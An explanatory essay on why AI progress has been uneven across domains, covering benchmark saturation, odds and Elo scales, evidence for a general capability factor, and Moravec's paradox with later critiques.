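# Differences in AI progress across perception, prediction, generation, control and robotics

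## Kinds of task and ways to measure progress

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to make machines do things that people need intelligence for, and it succeeded at some of those things decades before others. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997. Software matched people at labelling photographs in the mid-2010s, and by the early 2020s chatbots could write a passable essay. Robots succeed in only 12% of household tasks, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field. These histories are easier to compare if we sort tasks into domains, which are families of tasks whose progress can be tracked separately.

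Perception is working out what is present in images, sound or other sensor data, such as finding the faces in a photograph. Prediction is estimating something not yet known, such as whether it will rain tomorrow. Generation is producing new text, images, sound or video, as a chatbot does when it drafts a letter. Optimisation is searching for the best solution under a stated measure, such as the quickest route round twelve delivery addresses. Control is repeatedly choosing actions in response to the results of earlier ones, as cruise control does to hold a car's speed when the road starts to climb. Embodiment is acting through a physical body, which adds difficulties such as contact forces, wear and delays. A robot vacuum cleaner, for example, can get caught on the fringe of a rug.

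These domains overlap a good deal. A robot folding a shirt has to perceive where the collar is, predict how the cloth will fall and control its grippers as the cloth moves. If it drops the shirt, the fault may lie in any of these abilities, and a single score for "robotics" doesn't show which. The OECD (2022) allowed for this overlap in its framework for classifying AI systems, which covers tasks such as recognition, event detection and forecasting, and includes a separate question about whether a system combines several of them, as content generators and control systems do.

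### Some terms from machine learning

Nearly all these systems are neural networks, programs with a very large number of values that training adjusts to improve the outputs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the making of a large model into stages. During pretraining, the model learns general patterns from a very large and varied set of text, pictures or sound. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as medical scans.

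In reinforcement learning, the model produces an output and receives a reward or a penalty, which shifts it towards outputs that earn more reward. The reward can come from human raters or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check that the answer is correct.

A multimodal model handles more than one kind of data, such as text and images, and these can include movement. A vision-language-action model takes in camera images and a written instruction and returns motor commands, for a robot arm for example, so a single model may cover perception, language and control.

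A scaling law is a formula, fitted to earlier training runs, that relates a model's error to its size, the amount of training data or the amount of compute (calculation) used. Typically, each tenfold increase in compute cuts the error by a roughly constant percentage, so researchers can estimate how much better a bigger model will be before they train it. Algorithmic progress lets a system reach the same performance with less compute or data. For example, a laboratory that finds a better training method might match last year's model with half the chips, and could use the other half to train a stronger model.

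A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them, used to compare different systems. It is saturated when the best systems all score near the top, so it can no longer separate them. Leading models gained 30 percentage points in a single year on Humanity's Last Exam, which its makers built to be hard for AI, and Stanford HAI report that tests meant to stay challenging for years now saturate in months. Scores can also overstate a system's ability. Some models' training data included the test questions, and Bengio and colleagues warn more generally that systems often do better in tests than in ordinary use.

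### Level, rate and the human line

People arguing about AI tend to conflate how good systems are now, how fast they are improving, and when they will surpass humans. A domain can look bad on one of these measures and good on another.

The OECD's AI Capability Indicators measure the level of AI capability, not how fast it is improving. A group of experts rated AI in nine domains from 1 to 5, where 5 means that AI can reproduce every aspect of the corresponding human ability. They rated vision at 3 and the manipulation of objects at 2. The ratings describe AI as of November 2024, and two years is a long time in this field. A 3 in vision is also not equivalent to a 3 in language, because each scale follows the history of its own domain, with the steps already achieved at the bottom and the remaining ones at the top. The OECD gives this design as an indirect reason why every rating was a 2 or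 a 3.

Measuring a rate of progress requires results from at least two dates. Stanford HAI found that the accuracy of AI agents, systems that carry out a task step by step with little supervision, rose from roughly 12% to 66.3% on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks. People score only about six points higher, near 72%.

When AI passes humans depends on its level of performance, its rate of improvement, and which humans it is compared with. AI can match an average adult years before it matches a specialist. A chart's starting point also affects how fast progress appears. Our World in Data's *Test scores of AI systems on various capabilities relative to human performance* (2024) sets human performance at 0 and the first AI result in each domain at −100. Suppose people score 90% on two tests, and the first AI scored 40% on one and 80% on the other. A gain of one percentage point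 then raises the first curve by 2 units and the second by 10. The second domain appears to progress faster only because its first AI score was closer to the human score, either because measurement began later or because the first system was already good.

Some scales are built without a human baseline. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* adds human results to an existing joint scale of AI models and benchmarks, on the grounds that a score of 2.54 on that scale is hard to interpret without them.

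### From percentages to odds

A success rate depends on both the system and the test, so the same system scores lower on a harder test. Household robots succeed in 12% of tasks, and computer agents' first scores on OSWorld were roughly 12%, but these figures are not evidence that household robots are now as advanced as computer agents were then.

A system's score can depend heavily on the choice of test. *How Much Has Embodied AI Progressed?* (Yang, Goh and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated tests for robot arms and estimated that a system scoring 50% on the median task of LIBERO, a 2023 benchmark, would score below 0.1% on the median task of RoboDojo, a 2026 benchmark. Scoring rules also differ. On a multiple-choice test with five options, random guessing scores 20% on average. Some robot benchmarks give partial marks for picking up an object even if the robot then misplaces it, while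 others count only complete success.

Even within one benchmark, the same percentage-point gain can represent different amounts of progress depending on the starting score, as odds show. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, or p/(1 − p). A system that succeeds 10% of the time has odds of 1 to 9. Doubling those odds to 2 to 9 raises its success rate to 2 in 11, or about 18%.

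| Success rate before | Odds before | Odds after doubling | Success rate after | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 2 to 9 | 18% | 8 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 67% | 17 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 18 to 1 | 95% | 5 |

In each row, the system's ratio of successes to failures has doubled. If that ratio doubled every year, a chart of the raw success percentage would rise slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, and a reader could easily mistake the last stretch for a slowdown.

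The Elo scale, which Arpad Elo devised for rating chess players, turns these multiplications into additions. If player A has rating $R_A$ and player B has rating $R_B$, then A's expected score p, with a draw counting as half a win, satisfies

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = 10^{(R_A - R_B)/400}$$

A lead of 400 points therefore means odds of 10 to 1, or a probability of 91%. Doubling the odds takes about 120 points, since 400 × log₁₀ 2 ≈ 120. Predictions depend only on the differences between ratings, so adding 1,000 to every rating doesn't change them, and a player rated 2,000 is not twice as good as one rated 1,000.

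Chess-style ratings can also compare AI models. On the Arena leaderboard, they are based on people's votes for the better of two models' answers. In March 2026, according to Stanford HAI, Anthropic was rated 1,503 and OpenAI 1,481, which means Anthropic should win about 53% of the votes between them. A task can also have a rating, equal to that of a system that succeeds on it half the time. Yang and colleagues rate robot systems and tasks this way, and they link separate benchmarks using systems that were tested on more than one.

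Ratings can express AI's level in points and its rate of progress in points per year. If AI is 300 points below the human line in one domain and gains 100 a year, it will reach the line in three years. If it is 600 points below in another domain but gains 400 a year, it will get there in eighteen months, despite starting from a lower level.

### Why capability has no natural unit

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that it is a mistake to treat doubled odds as doubled ability, and that every other measure now in use has a similar problem.

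The argument depends on an old distinction between kinds of scale. An ordinal scale only ranks things, like the finishing places in a race. On an interval scale, equal steps are equal amounts, so the increase from 1°C to 2°C is the same as from 2°C to 3°C. A ratio scale, such as Kelvin, also has a true zero. Celsius lacks one, which is why 2°C is not twice as hot as 1°C. Showing that AI progress is speeding up requires at least an interval scale of capability, and claiming that AI has become "ten times better" requires a ratio scale.

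Test scores do not supply either. Someone who gets six questions out of ten right in a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who gets four, but hardly anyone would conclude that the first person is 50% better. Lewis attributes this to two inferences: from the score to the thing the test measures, and from that thing to what people care about. Scores usually give the right order even when both inferences are fairly imprecise, but both must be very precise for scores to give the right sizes of the gaps.

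The difference between two Elo ratings gives the odds that one player will beat the other. In chess, those odds also reflect skill, because being good at chess is more or less the same as winning at it. In most work, the odds of winning don't show how much better one competitor is. A model that beats another on a coding test 99.9% of the time has odds of about 1,000 to 1, but it is not necessarily a thousand times better at coding. Lewis gives an example in which Alice is 10% more productive than Bob. An employer who can detect differences of 1% will hire Alice nearly every time, while one who notices only differences of 50% will find it much harder to choose. If each hiring decision counts as a game, Alice's lead in Elo is very large with the first employer and small with the second, even though the difference in productivity is the same.

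Lizka (2026), in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, reaches a similar view by examining how benchmarks are built. Most are loose collections of tasks, and a designer who includes many tasks of about the same difficulty stretches the scale at that point. FrontierMath, for example, consisted of 300 hard mathematics problems, with an extra-difficult tier added later. A gain of 20 percentage points on the original set means 60 more problems solved, but the curve looks the same whether the gain comes from a broad advance in mathematics or from one new skill that solves 60 similar problems. Even the ranking of models can depend on which problems are included. Lizka compares two Gemini models from late 2025, one of which solved more of the original problems (roughly 60% against 40%) while the other solved more of the extra-difficult tier (20% against 5%).

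I would not want to read either argument as showing that measurement is useless, and neither author does.

Rankings mostly remain meaningful without a unit of capability, as do milestones (the date a system first does a specified thing) and lags (such as how many months one group of models trails another). Lewis adds that people can often put gaps in rough order without a unit. For example, the gap in democracy between the United States and North Korea is larger than the gap between Iceland and the United States. For finer comparisons, Lewis recommends concrete indicators measured in their own units, such as security incidents or what customers will pay. Lizka is more willing to trust measures whose units exist outside the test, including the time horizon (the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes half the time), though Lewis doubts that even hours are a unit of capability.

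The lack of a unit may not be permanent. Temperature had none until physicists had spent a long time improving their theories and thermometers together, and Lewis leaves open that AI could go the same way. For now, it is much safer to compare when domains reached particular abilities than how fast they are improving. Dates are enough to support the claim that software could label photographs as well as people before robots could tidy a kitchen, but "vision is improving twice as fast as robotics" has no clear meaning until somebody names the tasks and the scale.

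The rival explanations of uneven progress have to account for those dates. One is based on a single general capability that improves every domain, another on how long ago each human skill evolved, and a third on the supply of data and easy ways to check answers. They differ on why some domains advanced before others and on whether that order will last.

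## The view that one general capability lifts every domain

The simplest explanation of uneven progress is that AI has one general capability, which grows with computing power, and that domains differ only in how much of it they need. On this view, robots can't yet tidy a kitchen because tidying takes more of this capability than writing an essay does, and the next improvements to the best models will help with both.

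### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) reviewed 70 years of AI research and found the same pattern in one field after another. Researchers built their own understanding of a problem into a program, which helped at first but then stopped helping. Meanwhile, computing power got cheaper, and the breakthrough came from a general method that could use more of it. Sutton names two such methods: search, which tries many possibilities, and learning, which adjusts a program from examples or experience.

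The chess machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on deep search, to the dismay of researchers who had spent years trying to capture how people understand the game. In speech recognition, statistical methods that did much more calculation outperformed programs with built-in knowledge of phonemes and the human vocal tract. In vision, neural networks that learn from images replaced hand-designed detectors for edges and shapes.

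Sutton's examples are all separate systems, though. The chess machine couldn't recognise a spoken word, and search and learning succeeded in Go about 20 years later than in chess. The lesson is a good guide to which kind of method will win in a domain, but not to when it will win or whether a gain in one domain will carry over to another.

Large language models made that second, stronger claim plausible. Developers trained them on largely unsorted web pages to predict the next piece of text, and the models overtook specialised programs on many language tasks. Since the same training had improved all those skills, it became reasonable to ask whether a model's scores on different tests reflect a single ability.

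### Joining many tests into one scale

That question is hard to answer because benchmarks saturate so quickly that few models are tested on the same ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) worked around this in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* with a method that Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, uses for its Epoch Capabilities Index.

The method gives each model one number for its capability, C. Each benchmark gets two numbers, a difficulty D and a slope s. Leaving aside lucky guesses, the expected score is

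$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s(C - D)}}$$

This is nearly the Elo formula, with a benchmark in place of the opponent and a slope that sets how quickly scores rise with capability.

As with Yang and colleagues' robot ratings, models that have taken several tests link those tests together. Suppose an early model scores 40% on an old test and 0% on a new one, while a recent model scores 100% and 50%. We can tell very little from the 0% and the 100% about how far apart the two models are. But if a model from the years between scores 85% on the old test and 10% on the new one, we can see how much harder the new test is and use that to work out the gap between the first two models. Ho and colleagues fitted about 40 benchmarks and 200 models this way.

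Epoch AI set the scale arbitrarily, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It rates only models with at least four benchmark results. The best score rose from 122 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, according to Globaia, which charts Epoch's data.

The index assumes that capability is one thing, so it can't prove it, and Ho and colleagues themselves call the single number over-simplified. The evidence is in how well one number per model predicts that model's benchmark scores. It would predict them badly if skill at maths had nothing to do with skill at coding, but Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that it predicts them very well.

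### How closely the scores move together

Epoch AI also measured the rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks, which is 1 when models rank in the same order on both and 0 when the two orders are unrelated. Across about 15 benchmarks, the median correlation was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. A model's rank in mathematics therefore predicts its rank on a coding test nearly as well as its rank on another coding test does.

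Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of scores across all the benchmarks that captures as much as possible of the variation between models, then the weighted sum that captures most of what remains, and so on. In Epoch AI's data, the first component accounts for about half the variance. Its main weights are all positive and fairly similar, from 0.30 for a test of PhD-level science to 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath, so a model that scores highly on it does well on most of the benchmarks. The second component is borderline, and the rest look like noise.

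These correlations could arise even if the tests draw on different abilities, because newer models tend to do better on most tests. Spelling scores and long-jump distances would likewise correlate strongly among children aged five to fifteen, because older children do better at both. One of the benchmarks in Epoch AI's comparison has results for models from 2019 to 2025, and almost any other test would rank models released that far apart in the same order.

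Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, corrected for release dates. The data were 19 models' scores on five benchmarks, covering general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, coding and PhD-level science. In the raw scores the first component held 90% of the variance. Krakauer then calculated the score that each benchmark's trend would predict for a model's release date, and kept only the amount by which the model beat or missed it. The first component still held 77%, and all ten pairs of benchmarks still correlated positively. Models that are good for their date at one of these tests tend to be good for their date at the others, and this is probably the best single piece of evidence for a general capability. (Epoch AI's share is lower probably because its collection is more varied, with videos and computer games as well as exam questions.)

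Krakauer also found signs that the common factor is weakening. The first component accounted for 92% of the variance among seven models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 77% among seven from the following six months. On a set of four benchmarks, it fell to 64% for the latest period, but only four models had the scores needed. Krakauer attributes the decline to specialisation, as laboratories stopped all relying on bigger models and more text, and began tuning some models for code and others for long chains of reasoning.

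That may be right, but the tests were also getting too easy. Average scores rose from 59% to 80% between the first two periods. When scores bunch together near the top, chance accounts for more of the remaining differences, so correlations fall. Krakauer's checks did not confirm a second factor in any period with enough data to test.

I am also not persuaded by Krakauer's further claim that skills trade off against each other once the general component is removed. Most of the leftover correlations are negative, averaging −0.24. But with five benchmarks of nearly equal weight, removing the common component forces each model's leftovers to add up to roughly zero, which by itself produces an average correlation of about −0.25. The pattern within the leftovers is more informative. Competition maths correlates with science, and school arithmetic correlates with coding.

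### Deep and contingent worlds

Even if the common factor is real, it could have two quite different causes, which Epoch AI calls the "deep" and "contingent" worlds. In the deep world, a single ability determines how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks. Developers can only raise that one ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the contingent world, a model has many separate abilities, and improving one doesn't improve the others. But customers want models that can do a bit of everything, so developers pay to improve all the abilities at once, and the scores rise together.

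Psychologists have argued over a similar question for more than a century, as Krakauer recounts. In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed a general intelligence as the cause. Godfrey Thomson replied in 1916 that the same correlations would appear if each test drew on a different but overlapping sample of many small abilities, so the correlations alone can't show which explanation is right.

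AI history has examples of both narrow and general progress. AlphaGo was superhuman at Go but could not do anything else, while the early language models improved at dozens of tasks that nobody had trained them for individually.

Epoch AI's second component is slight evidence for the contingent world. Its largest positive weights are on agent tasks, such as office work and operating a computer, and its negative weights are on video, visual puzzles and very hard mathematics. The component is called "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models are all versions of Anthropic's Claude, while the five lowest are all from OpenAI. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents. In a deep world, that work should have improved the models' mathematics and vision just as much, but it apparently didn't.

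This evidence is thin, as Epoch AI says, because the component is barely distinguishable from noise. The pattern may not have lasted either. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* reports that Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, came second on average to Gemini 3 Pro on both a set of text tests and a set of vision tests. This result is possible in both worlds, because Anthropic could have started investing in vision.

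Developers' spending may be better evidence. They invest heavily in specialised training data, including practice environments for particular industries, which would be an odd use of money if general improvements raised performance in those industries anyway. Epoch AI points out, though, that training on one industry's tasks might also help with others. A cleaner test would be to check whether scores on an unusual kind of task still follow the general factor, but outsiders don't know what the models saw in training, so they can't tell which tasks are unusual for a model.

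In the deep world, a neglected domain catches up as general models improve, but in the contingent world it stays where it is, because "every percentage point of improvement on every benchmark must be paid for".

### Broad gains in written work

Benchmarks are a small and unusual sample of what people do. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) sampled much more widely. The researchers, from MIT FutureTech, started with the US Department of Labor's list of the tasks in each occupation and kept those where a language model might save at least 10% of a worker's time. They had GPT-5 write realistic examples of 6,648 of these tasks, then had 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025 answer them.

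People with at least six months' experience in the occupation then gave the answers 60,845 ratings from 1 to 9, without being told AI had produced them. A 7 meant a manager would accept the work without edits, an 8 meant it matched an average worker's, and a 9 meant it was better. Across all models, 60% of answers got at least a 7, about 50% got at least an 8, and 27% got a 9.

Mertens and colleagues found that progress comes as a "rising tide" that lifts everything a little, rather than in "crashing waves" that take a narrow set of tasks from near-certain failure to near-certain success. Newer models beat older ones by about the same amount on short tasks as on long ones, and the gains were broadly similar across kinds of job, with a few exceptions. The success rate averaged 60% and fell by only about 6.6 percentage points for tasks that take a person ten times as long. Between the second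 quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the best models' success rate on tasks that take people an hour and a half rose from roughly 60% to above 70%.

If that trend continued, models would succeed at 88% to 97% of these tasks by 2030, at the minimally sufficient level. Mertens and colleagues call this an upper bound, because growth in computing power and improvements in algorithms may both slow.

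Success rates ran from 49.8% in legal work to 69.0% in installation, maintenance and repair. The latter figure covers only the written part of those jobs, because the study excluded purely physical tasks. The study also put all the necessary information into a prompt of about 150 words and asked for answers of at most 700 words. No model had to open a file, use software or ask a colleague a question.

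Whole projects are much harder. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on real freelance jobs in areas such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Human judges compare the results with a paid professional's work. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that the best agent's work was at least as good as the professional's in 16.1% of projects, and that the figure was 2.5% under eight months earlier.

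So AI abilities do improve together across written work. A single underlying capability would explain this, but the way developers happen to train models would explain it nearly as well, since their training text comes from practically every profession.

### Uneven profiles

A general factor means that models that are better in one domain tend to be better in the others too. Every model could still be excellent at recalling facts and poor at spatial puzzles. Correlations between models don't measure this unevenness, so we need to compare models with people.

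The Epoch index's single scale no longer fits once people are added. Most people score almost perfectly on abstract visual puzzles and close to chance on PhD-level science questions, while many models do the reverse, and a single score per test-taker can't reproduce both rankings. A version of the index from August 2026 therefore gives each test-taker four scores: fluid intelligence (mainly those puzzles), scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic work, and older question-answering tests. These predict held-out results much better than a single score does. The best models scored above every group of humans on scientific knowledge and reasoning but still below experts on fluid intelligence.

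The four axes are uncertain because only 6% of the possible scores exist. Fitting a single set of axes required extra assumptions, and even with them, four out of ten runs placed the human groups differently. However, the mismatch that prompted the fit is visible in the raw scores.

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They score AI on ten abilities, worth 10 points each. The abilities come from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists built from a century of test results.

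| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The total more than doubled from GPT-4 to GPT-5, but three of the ten scores didn't change. The rises in mathematics and reasoning are what a growing general capability would produce. The rise in hearing from 0 to 6 looks more like a developer adding an ability than a general one spreading, because GPT-4 couldn't process sound at all. Memory storage is the hardest result to reconcile with the view that one general capability lifts every domain. GPT-5 was much better at algebra, but neither model could retain new information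 from its experiences. Hendrycks and colleagues add that strengths can hide such gaps. For example, when users paste whole documents into a prompt, the model's large working memory compensates for the long-term memory it lacks.

The total scores are less trustworthy than the profile of scores on separate abilities. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) observes that AI researchers can't revise the theory that supplies the ten abilities, but can choose the weights, how to adapt human tests to machines, and how to combine the results. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to the ordinary average because it lets strong abilities make up for weak ones. A geometric average, which is the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together, would give GPT-5 a total of zero because at least one of its scores is zero.

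The profile is also old. Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models on their website in August 2026, although the best score on Epoch AI's index has risen by 24 points since GPT-5. Today's models may have a flatter or more jagged profile.

### Domains outside the data

Nearly all of this evidence comes from language models. A program that forecasts the weather doesn't answer exam questions, so it isn't on Epoch AI's index, and Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model can get a low rating even if it is very capable in its own field. The benchmarks include some video and some control of computers and games, but none requires a body. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately left out motor skills and touch.

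The 0.68 correlation between categories is therefore between skills such as mathematics and coding, which a language model learns through the same text-based training. Nobody can calculate the equivalent correlation between mathematics and folding laundry until the same systems have attempted both. General language models that direct robots now make that comparison possible. If the deep view is right, the models that lead on the index should also be the best at folding laundry.

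## The view that skills old in evolution come last

If domains differ only in how much general capability they need, we still have to explain why folding a shirt would need more of it than proving a theorem. The best-known explanation is evolutionary. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so natural selection has had time to make brains extremely good at both. Algebra is a few thousand years old and most people find it hard, so the human standard a machine has to match is much lower.

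### Moravec's paradox

The roboticist Hans Moravec described this pattern, now called Moravec's paradox, in the 1988 book *Mind Children*. Computers could already play draughts or take intelligence tests at an adult's level, but giving them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old was "difficult or impossible". Moravec argued that the sensory and motor parts of the brain had evolved over a billion years, while abstract thought was perhaps less than 100,000 years old. In Moravec's view, seeing feels easier than reasoning because nearly everyone is superb at it, while people have barely begun to master reasoning.

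The idea came from work on robots. In *Robots That Rove*, Moravec (1984) described a camera-guided cart that took five hours to cross a room. An average computer at the time could add a million large numbers in a second. Moravec blamed the cart's slowness on weak computers. He used what biologists knew about the retina to estimate that vision programs ran 100,000 times slower than an animal's visual system.

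Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, pictured human skills as a landscape and computing power as a rising flood. He put arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks.

A year later, in *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec wrote that it would count against this picture if robots still lacked some skills once computers had enough power to match the whole brain, which he put at 100 trillion instructions per second. A single modern AI chip is already in that range, and household robots still fail at most tasks, so a shortage of raw computing power can't be the whole explanation.

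### Erdil's version

Erdil (2024), in *Moravec’s paradox and its implications*, keeps the evolutionary explanation but puts the brain's advantage in its algorithms.

The argument starts from the genome's limited storage. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, and recording the strength of each in one byte would take 100 terabytes. Erdil puts the human genome at about 400 megabytes, which is 250,000 times too small to hold that record. Genes therefore can't list the brain's connections. They can specify its layout, its method of learning and some basic instincts, but the brain has to learn the rest within a lifetime.

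Erdil then estimates how much calculation that learning takes. Each synapse fires between 1 and 100 times a second, and each firing does roughly the work of one multiplication and addition in an artificial network. A person lives for about a billion seconds before the age of 30, so the total is

$$10^{14} \times (1 \text{ to } 100) \times 10^{9} = 10^{23} \text{ to } 10^{25} \text{ operations}$$

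AI developers already use more computation than this. In mid-2026 Epoch AI listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, or 50 to 5,000 times Erdil's figure for a brain. Large models also train on far more data than a person takes in. Erdil reasons that they would already be superhuman if they learned as efficiently as brains do, and that since they were not, brains must have better algorithms for at least some skills.

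On this view, the skills that come last should be both old and valuable for survival, because natural selection is slow and works only on what affects survival and reproduction. Sight and muscle control meet both conditions, but general reasoning is too new. Basic communication is old, but Erdil argues that it faced little selection until human culture took off, because communicating well is of little use when everyone around you does it badly. As this view would predict, computers exchange information much faster than people can.

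The inference from a small genome to lifetime learning is open to dispute. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, starts from the same mismatch but concludes that most animal behaviour is innate. A colt walks within hours of birth and spiders are born ready to hunt, so they have very little time to learn these skills. Genes don't have to list every connection, because a short set of wiring rules can generate many of them.

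Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, tried this on a network that reads handwritten digits and has about 600,000 adjustable values. They trained a much smaller network, with about 2,000, to generate the values of the larger one, roughly as genes generate a brain. The digit reader then scored 94% before any training of its own, against about 98% for an ordinary network after full training. However, this compression was only 322-fold, while the human cortex would need 100,000-fold to a million-fold compression. The head start also didn't help the network learn to sort pictures of clothing.

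If Zador is right, Erdil's total leaves out the large part of the brain's training that happened through evolution in earlier animals. Old skills would then still be hard for AI, perhaps harder than Erdil thinks, because a better way of learning within one lifetime would not replace what animals are born with.

### The gap between ordinary and excellent

We can't directly observe how strongly evolution selected for a skill, so Erdil proposes looking at the gap between the median person and the best performers after equal training. Strong selection leaves almost everyone with a good version of the skill, which keeps the gap small. The wider the gap, the sooner AI should manage the task. Erdil thinks the paradox surprises people because we judge a task's difficulty by how far the experts are ahead of us.

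The gap between people is wide in mathematics. Erdil suggests that some people could easily be ten times as productive as others at mathematical research for genetic reasons, and Moravec put the best mental calculators at about 100 times the average person's speed. The indicator implies that AI should do mathematics early, and computers were multiplying ten-digit numbers in the 1950s.

The gap between ordinary and expert walkers is narrow. Nearly every healthy adult walks well, and the fastest race walkers go only about three times as fast as an ordinary pedestrian, after years of training that we discount when using the indicator. Walking should therefore come late, and it did. But it may not be last. In April 2026 a humanoid robot ran a half-marathon in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, according to the Associated Press's *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, defeating the human world record*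 (2026). However, a road race mostly tests speed and endurance, while everyday walking also involves stairs, ice and toys on the floor.

The size of a gap depends on what one measures. A professional tennis player serves less than twice as fast as a good club player but would win almost every game. Tennis is therefore a skill AI should master late if the gap is measured by serving speed, but early if it is measured by games won, even though tennis is as physical as walking. Erdil admits that the indicator doesn't always work and treats it as one signal among many.

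### Narayanan's objections

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that there is a pattern to explain. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, published in AI as Normal Technology in January 2026, he sorts tasks by whether they are hard for people and whether they are hard for AI.

| | Easy for AI | Hard for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Easy for people | Judging an image's brightness, noughts and crosses | Playing football |
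| Hard for people | Searching the web | Predicting hit songs or share prices |

Narayanan argues that AI researchers mostly discuss tasks like football and web search. Programmers solve thousands of tasks like noughts and crosses without anyone remarking on it, and hardly anyone makes progress on tasks like predicting hit songs. If each of the four cells held 25 tasks, a task's difficulty for people would not predict its difficulty for AI. If the two neglected cells were removed, difficulty for people and difficulty for AI would have a perfect negative correlation across the remaining 50 tasks.

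This is a good objection to the slogan that whatever is hard for people is easy for AI. It is a weaker objection to Erdil's claim, which is about which tasks AI will master first. Erdil also thinks that how hard a task is for people is related to how hard it is for AI.

Computer vision is harder for Erdil's theory to explain. Narayanan points out that it was a standard example of the paradox until deep learning sharply improved object recognition around 2012. The main scientific ideas dated from the 1980s but needed graphics chips to become practical. Vision came some 60 years after arithmetic, as the theory predicts. But sight is much older than language, so its age implies that it should have come after language too. Instead, software matched people at labelling photographs several years before chatbots could write a passable essay. Erdil's theory can explain that only through its other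 half, that plentiful training data can make up for worse algorithms.

Models also still struggle with some visual tasks. *Visual Language Models show widespread visual deficits on neuropsychological tests* (2025) used the kind of tests that psychologists give to patients, and found that models which recognise faces and landmarks very well had trouble with apparently simpler tasks. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) set tasks such as counting regions, shapes or tangled loops. Three people averaged 96.1%, while the best of six leading models, GPT-5.5, got 10.6%. Following a line with your eyes is hardly a newer skill than recognising a face, so evolutionary age doesn't explain why models learned to recognise faces so long before they learned to follow lines.

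### What a fair test would need

Narayanan also objects that nobody has tested the paradox, and Lambert (2023) had already noted in *Can robotics take off like GenAI?* that it rests on observation rather than theory. Two benchmarks from 2026 come close to a partial test because they compare how difficult each task is for humans and for AI.

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a harder successor to the computer-use benchmark, grouped tasks by how long they would take a person. Of the tasks longer than two hours, 76.3% were hard for agents, compared with 44.4% of those under half an hour. The slogan predicts the reverse. However, only 11.1% of the short tasks were easy for agents, which the researchers attribute to the demands of perceiving and interacting with the screen.

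*CogToM* (2026) tested whether language models can work out what other people know, want or feel. It compared the models' accuracy on each type of question with how often two human experts agreed on the answer. Models were mostly more accurate where the experts agreed more often. The main exceptions were questions on which the experts agreed more than 90% of the time but the models averaged between 30% and 80%. Among these, the models scored lowest on questions about perception. In both benchmarks, then, what is hard for people tends to be hard for AI, except when perception is involved, which is roughly what Erdil would expect.

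Neither benchmark involves a body, and their designers chose tasks that interested AI researchers. A fair test would start from a list of tasks drawn up without AI in mind, including physical work and dull tasks that a few lines of code can do. It would measure how hard each task is for people by their time or errors, and have AI systems attempt every task. Biologists who hadn't seen the results would estimate how old each skill is. The test would also need to record how much data and money had gone into each task. Old skills tend to be the ones nobody writes down, so without those records an effect of age would look the same as an effect of scarce data.

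Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, solved the sampling problem by using more than 19,000 tasks from the US Department of Labor's list. Three AI models scored each task on Erdil's gap between people, the supply of data, unspoken know-how and the brain's algorithmic advantage. Management, science and engineering scored as the most exposed to automation, and maintenance, agriculture and construction as the least. No system attempted any of the tasks, so the scores are best read as predictions that somebody could now check.

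### Erdil's order in late 2026

In December 2024 Erdil expected AI to take over four kinds of work relatively early: the abstract parts of mathematics and science, software engineering, art that needs no physical skill (novels, music, digital images), and substantial parts of senior management. Car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons would come later because their work needs dexterity. Teachers and pharmacists also work in person, but on this view that is not enough to protect their jobs, because they don't need complex motor skills.

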